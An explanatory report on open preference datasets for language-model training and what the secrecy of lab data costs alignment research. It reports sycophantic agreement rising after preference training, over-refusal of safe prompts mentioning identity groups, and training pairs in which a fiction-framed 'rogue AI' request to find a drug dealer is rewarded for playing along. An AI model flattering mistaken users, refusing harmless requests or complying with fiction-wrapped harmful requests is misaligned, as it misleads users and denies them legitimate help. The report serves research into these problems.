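To build preference data, AI2 sent each prompt to four models from a pool of open and commercial ones, and GPT-4o scored the responses on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback. The response with the highest average score became the chosen one, and AI2 picked the rejected one at random from the other three. In some comparisons, called on-policy, one of the two responses came from the Tülu model that AI2 was training. The initial set had 19,444 on-policy comparisons and 96,911 others. In AI2's tests, adding on-policy data gave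 better results than using other models' responses alone.

AI2 made nearly 20,000 of the comparisons without a judge. For each one, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its requirements, such as a limit of ten items, and AI2 used an answer to the easier prompt as the rejected response to the original. The final collection had 354,192 comparisons. AI2 used 271,409 of them for its 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for its 70-billion-parameter model.

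AI2 trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but calculates a response's score from the language model itself. In AI2's version:

**score = β × (average log-probability per token now − the same average before this stage)**

A response therefore scores well if training has made it more likely. AI2 set β to 5, so if training raises the average for the chosen response by 0.05 and lowers it for the rejected one by 0.05, the scores are 0.25 and −0.25. The formula turns the difference of 0.5 into a 62% chance that the judge prefers the chosen response, and training adjusts the model to increase that probability. In one comparison, reinforcement learning with a reward model took AI2 about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one and did slightly better. Reductions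 like these make preference training practical for groups without a lab's computing budget.

The table shows average test scores after each stage. The 405-billion-parameter model's scores come from a slightly different set of tests, so they aren't comparable with the others.

| Tülu 3 model | After demonstrations | After preference data | After tasks software can check | Safety score at each stage |
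|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 93.1, 87.2, 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 94.4, 89.0, 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 87.7, 85.5, 86.7 |

Most of the improvement after demonstrations came from the preference stage. For the smallest model, though, over two-fifths of that gain came from AlpacaEval, a chat test that also uses a model as judge. The model's average gain was 4.1 points across all twelve tests, but about 2.6 without AlpacaEval. Safety scores, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, fell at all three sizes. This may be partly because GPT-4o's four criteria didn't include harmlessness.

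AI2 also tested whether it needed GPT-4o as a judge. Models trained on labels from five different judges had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was only 0.1 points behind GPT-4o. AI2 chose GPT-4o because it was cheap and easy to use.

In another experiment, AI2 took the prompts from three existing preference datasets, including Nvidia's HelpSteer2, and produced new responses and labels with its own method. Models trained on the new versions were better than those trained on the originals. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o is a better judge than the people who made some of the original labels, because AI2 also replaced the responses, often with better ones from newer models.

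Legally usable prompts were harder to find than judgements. Lambert and colleagues traced where each public dataset came from and dropped those with unclear or restrictive licences. They excluded ShareGPT because its users had not consented, and took prompts from WildChat instead. For the same reason, they removed ShareGPT's prompts from UltraFeedback and left HelpSteer2 out of the final mix.

For each stage, AI2 released the data and the resulting model. It also published the reward model, training code, evaluation software and a description of methods that hadn't worked. Its next family of models, OLMo 2, used much the same method. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes separate preference datasets for the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions, so that each could learn from responses by a model of its own size.

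### Comparisons without a judge in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, AI2 made many of its preference comparisons without judging the responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset of 200,000 prompts for the "Think" models, which reason at length before they answer. For each prompt, AI2 took the chosen response from Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected response from a version with only 0.6 billion. It assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

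This works because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Olmo had already learned most of what it could by imitation, and AI2 found that training it further to imitate the larger Qwen model's answers made it worse, while pairing the same answers with much weaker ones improved it. The 7-billion-parameter Think model's average on ten tests rose from 70.1 to 72.7 after the preference stage and to 74.1 after reinforcement learning. When AI2 skipped the preference stage, the final average was 71.9. Each figure comes from a single run.

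For the Instruct models, which answer directly, AI2 combined both approaches. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data includes 125,000 pairs from a strong and a weak Qwen model and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with a user who is wrong, more than doubled after this stage. The researchers trained separate models on each kind of pair and found less sycophantic agreement in those trained on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged. They could run this test because AI2 had published both sets.

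The Olmo 3 release includes the data for every stage from pretraining onwards, intermediate versions of the models, training code and logs. The 200,000 prompts for the Think models include 32,778 from UltraFeedback and 1,762 from OpenAssistant, both older open projects.

These pairs don't show what people want from a chatbot. Ettinger and colleagues treat preference training mainly as a way to make models more capable, while earlier work used it to match human values. AI2 has given outsiders a complete, working example of modern post-training, which is very useful for studying methods but can't replace the private records of human choices at OpenAI or Anthropic.

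### Why AI2 can publish

AI2's mission and funding make publication much easier. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up as a non-profit research institute, and it relies mainly on donations and grants. If another developer uses AI2's data to build a better chatbot, AI2 doesn't lose customers, and it can count the reuse as a success. Ettinger and colleagues argue that anyone who releases a leading model should make the whole development process public. The work still needs funding, since the computing for the 32-billion-parameter Think model would cost about $2.75 million at market prices, before salaries or failed experiments.

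AI2 also takes its prompts from public datasets or has models write them, so it has no customer chats to protect. It uses a model to judge the responses, so it has no vendor or labellers to consider. A frontier lab could make and publish data the same way while keeping its human comparisons private.

### PRISM and the study of disagreement

Averaging people's choices can improve a reward model, but it hides who wanted what. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings from 1,500 paid participants to their detailed, pseudonymous profiles. The participants came from 75 countries and included 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US, with each sample matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

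Before using any chatbot, participants described their values and wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. They then chose their own conversation topics and rated responses from a pool of 21 models, 12 of them commercial. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised training, explains that the model with the highest first rating continued the conversation and offered two responses at each later turn. Researchers can therefore compare what people said they wanted with what they rated highly.

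PRISM has two main weaknesses for studying disagreement. About 99% of it is in English, and only one person judged each prompt. If one participant likes cautious answers and another doesn't, the reason could be that they asked about different things.

### Meta's Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) thought PRISM's responses were also too alike, and that recruiting more people wouldn't solve this. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four responses are secular, people who want a religious answer can't show that by choosing among them.

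To see how common this was, they surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models. People's choices varied widely on two scales from research on world values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

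They solved this by asking one model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. The share of response sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. In a test on PRISM's prompts, models fine-tuned on these varied responses beat the original models at expressing a chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time. With ordinary responses, the result was close to chance. Because GPT-4o made the choices, the experiment shows that varied responses make a preference easier to learn, but it doesn't measure how well the models served real people.

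Meta then paid 3,603 people to make 233,319 choices for a public dataset, Community Alignment. Each choice was between four responses, so it gives three pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, about 700,000 pairs in all. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see where people disagree about the same responses. People explained 44% of their choices in writing.

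Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. If each choice took two minutes, wages would have totaled between $220,000 and $700,000, which Meta could afford far more easily than a university department could.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in the English part of the data, the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 16.5% of comparisons and less in 15.7%. A reward model trained on these choices would therefore learn little preference for flattery, which may be another benefit of the varied responses.

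Community Alignment shows that a large developer can still publish preference data if it collects the data for research. Meta hired the labellers through an outside platform and still had the right to release their choices. It has never published the comparisons behind its Llama chatbots. A competitor would learn much less from Community Alignment than from those comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues asked people for their own preferences, as OpenAI did with CoVal.

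### The open datasets compared

The table leaves out datasets made mainly for safety training. The OpenAssistant count comes from Cui and colleagues, and the PRISM count comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source of judgements | Size | Languages | Information about the judges | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | 17,966 comparisons | 35, mostly English and Spanish | Survey of 270 contributors | Published in full |
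| Stanford Human Preferences (2023) | Reddit votes | 385,563 comparisons | English | None on individual voters | None existed |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | 340,025 comparisons | Mainly English | Name of the model | Prompts for the judge published |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Mostly GPT-4o | 354,192 comparisons | Mainly English | Name of the model | Prompts for the judge published |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | None: larger model assumed better | 200,000 prompts | Mainly English | Not applicable | None needed |
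| PRISM (2024) | Paid participants | 27,172 comparisons | 99% English | Detailed profile for each person | Participants wrote their own criteria |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Paid labellers | 233,319 four-way choices | 66% not in English | Choices separated by person, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | Procedure described, including training and attention tests |

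## What has the loss of lab data cost alignment research?

Outside researchers can still study how preference data changes a model, but only with public datasets and open models. They can't check whether their findings hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Nobody can count the studies that researchers never started for lack of data, so any estimate of the harm has to rely on the research that open data has made possible.

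### Four years of HH-RLHF

Researchers still use Anthropic's 2022 conversations as a standard test. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, April 2026) uses them to test a way of steering a model's answers without retraining it. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, May 2026) uses them to check a theory about training on preferences that several organisations hold separately. Its experiment used five simulated participants with 120 comparisons each and trained a model with only 82 million parameters. A Meta study of sycophancy from the autumn also relies on the Anthropic conversations.

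The age of the data matters more in some of these studies than in others. Jiang mainly needed preferences that differed between participants, which old data can provide. Ashrafi and colleagues measured how often a judging model preferred their system's answer to the one Anthropic's workers had chosen. Their full method won 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the judge. Such win rates are a fair way to compare two methods, but the answers the workers chose are often bad.

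By the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, the dataset had been cited more than 1,000 times and used to train over 200 models. They read 400 conversations from the harmlessness data to develop categories, then classified about 4,200 of the chosen responses, a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% refused for a good reason or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and workers had picked them because the alternative was worse. Only one person classified each conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

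Workers defined "harmful" for themselves, and their definitions varied widely. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The records don't mark severity, so a model trained on them gives both kinds of question the same weight.

The audit also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness data. To see what a model would learn from this, the researchers trained three older models without extensive safety training. They used the helpfulness data alone, the full dataset, and a version that excluded every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe prompts the model refused, then the share of safe prompts it refused.

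| Training data | GPT-2 large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1%, 0.1% | 1.4%, 0.1% | 1.0%, 0.1% |
| Full dataset | 61.2%, 33.7% | 44.2%, 16.0% | 62.5%, 26.0% |
| Without identity terms | 49.2%, 23.2% | 39.3%, 17.2% | 59.3%, 21.4% |

After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Removing the identity terms reduced this problem, but it also removed many examples of refusal, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing less overall. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also count some confused answers as refusals.

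Anyone who trains on HH-RLHF can now correct for these faults. Anthropic may have corrected them in its later data, but outsiders can't check.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Researchers can do much more when a developer publishes its whole training process. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear in its training data. For one of AI2's models, that data includes 1.7 million post-training documents. A match suggests where some wording came from, but it doesn't explain why the model refuses one request and accepts another.

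Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, wanted to predict what a model would learn from preference data before training it. In September 2026 AI2 described how Goodfire had used Dolci, the preference dataset behind Olmo 3, to trace unwanted behaviour to individual comparisons.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) runs both responses in every pair through a model that has learned from demonstrations but not yet from preferences. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of "features", records which features are active. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a table. The paper then groups pairs whose responses cover similar things, ignoring which response won, and checks whether each feature tends to appear in the winning or the losing response.

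Suppose 100 pairs involve crimes in fictional settings. The refusal feature is active only in the rejected response in 70 of them, only in the chosen response in 10, and in both or neither in the other 20. Counting these as −1, +1 and 0 gives an average of −0.6. If the average for the rest of the dataset is +0.1, the difference is −0.7, and the method predicts that training will make the model refuse such requests less. Subtracting the average for the rest matters because chosen responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

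To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed. Narrower predictions about particular kinds of prompt, made with another version of the method, accounted for 58%.

The method correctly predicted that the training would weaken the model's refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on either Dolci or the Tülu 3 data made models more likely to help with harmful requests, which fits the fall in AI2's own safety scores for Tülu 3. Many of the preference pairs responsible for this used fiction as an excuse for the harmful request. In one, the user describes a world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses.

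The researchers then changed the training to correct this. The most reliable fix adjusts the reward directly:

**new reward = reward − λ × (score for the unwanted concept)**

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign strengthens a wanted behaviour such as refusal. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

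An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, gives more direct evidence that particular comparisons cause particular behaviour. Preference training had taught OLMo 2 7B to accept harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request for a false message about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses showed a similar difference. Removing the 30,000 most similar pairs out of 378,000 and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs instead cut them by 78%.

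Goodfire also found behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. Dolci contains requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die, and the model learned to write them enthusiastically. Removing the matching comparisons didn't fully solve the problem. The researchers then found a much larger group of similar stories in AI2's demonstrations, which they could search only because AI2 had published them too.

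However, Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct only four narrow behaviours, including the fan fiction and flattering users who ask nonsensical physics questions. Of the changes, only the reduction in invented web links was statistically significant. Goodfire is also building the method into a product, and AI2 has an interest in showing its open data is useful.

Data filtering has worked less well elsewhere, so having the data doesn't guarantee that researchers can explain a model's behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee looked for the sources of seven behaviours in Olmo 3's demonstrations. For behaviours other than refusals, removing the most suspect 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. The model told users that their feelings were valid just as often after filtering, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples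 did so. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had picked up many of these habits before post-training. They used only 1% of the demonstrations and a form of training that takes less compute, so a full run might turn out differently.

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

One common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and models learn this from the labels. Meta's researchers tested this explanation on three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, aiming to separate flattery from justified agreement. A chatbot should agree with a user who says smoking is harmful, but not with one who says it was fair to read his girlfriend's messages because she had seemed distant.

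They used a model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score each response from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 examples. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap | Gap for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
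|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement overall, but only slightly, and often where the user was right. The last column matters more for alignment. Visitors to the voting site Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement even when a moral claim was mistaken, while Community Alignment's paid labellers slightly favoured disagreement. The two groups saw different prompts and responses and worked under different conditions, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

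Meta researchers wrote the study, but they didn't report results for the comparisons used to train Llama. Results from the three public datasets differed so much that nobody can assume any of them predicts the results from a lab's private data.

### Questions that stay closed

The sycophancy study needed only the text of the comparisons and a model to grade them. Outsiders could repeat the analysis within weeks if OpenAI released its comparisons. Goodfire's work also required models from before and after preference training, access to their internal activity, and a recipe for retraining them. OpenAI and Anthropic provide none of these for their leading models. Anthropic's 2026 research pilot covered users' conversations and gave outsiders no training comparisons.

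Publishing the comparisons alone would still help. Researchers could train an open model on them, as Goodfire trained Llama on data that AI2 had made for Olmo. They would see what that model learns from the data, though Claude might have learned something different.

The effect of annotation guidelines is especially hard to study. If OpenAI released InstructGPT labels made under both its earlier and later instructions, researchers could estimate how much the change affected labelers' choices. Inspired by the researcher John Schulman, Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses, since that might encourage flattery. A lab that had collected data both ways could check, but outsiders would have to run a new experiment.

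Outsiders also don't know whose judgements shape the labs' models. PRISM and Community Alignment show how people in different countries disagree, but not whose choices shaped ChatGPT or how OpenAI resolved disagreements among those people. Open models don't make up for this, since none yet comes with a full, documented set of human preferences.

### How much research needs lab data?

Much alignment research doesn't need the labs' data. In academic tests, labels from models work about as well as human ones, and Goodfire made its discoveries in data that models had largely generated and labelled. Researchers can also test finished models without their training data, as Meta's researchers did in another part of the sycophancy study. When they gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points.

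But "about as well" usually refers to average benchmark scores. Two datasets can produce equally capable assistants that respond quite differently to a user who is mistaken. A researcher who wants to know what people value also can't use a model in place of people.

Even research that seems independent of lab data may depend on it. To test methods for detecting hidden problems, researchers often train "model organisms", models with a known flaw or quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used AI2's open preference data to build some of these. It also rebuilt three versions of one organism with training data generated in a different way, and the quirk was consistently harder to detect from the model's internal activity. A method that works on an organism might therefore fail on a commercial model because the lab made its training data differently.

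The loss of lab data has therefore mattered little to researchers who invent training methods, because they can compare methods on any public dataset. It has mattered more to those who want to explain why a particular chatbot flatters users or refuses requests, because that data is the most useful evidence.

### Paying for new data or inspecting the old

Governments and foundations could pay for some of the missing data. A university could choose 10,000 pairs of responses from an open model such as Olmo, then have ten people judge each pair under one set of guidelines and ten others judge it under a different set. That would take 200,000 judgements and cost roughly $200,000 to $2 million at Lambert's prices, excluding staff and computing. The university could publish both sets of guidelines, every individual judgement and the models trained on each set of judgements. Researchers could then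 measure directly how guidelines affect a model's behaviour and whose choices it follows. A national science funder could afford the project, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI's data has the same effects.

Finding that out would require access to the labs' own records. Labs could release old comparisons after a delay, or let outsiders audit current ones. For an audit, a lab could keep its files private, run the sycophancy grader on them itself, and publish the results as another row in the table above. Auditors would need to read some records to check the grader, but perhaps not many, since Meta's researchers validated theirs on 398 examples. The published percentages would reveal very little to a competitor and nothing about individual users.

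A lab could also run the prediction step of Goodfire's method on its comparisons without training anything. Testing a correction means training the model again, which takes much more computing power, and the lab would have to supply it.

The main weakness of such audits is that the lab controls what the auditors see. It could leave out an embarrassing batch of data, and nobody outside could repeat the analysis to find out. Auditors could reduce this risk by choosing the sample themselves from a complete list of the datasets used to train a named model. They would also need the right to publish unfavourable results. Even then, a lab that agreed to these terms voluntarily could refuse them the following year.
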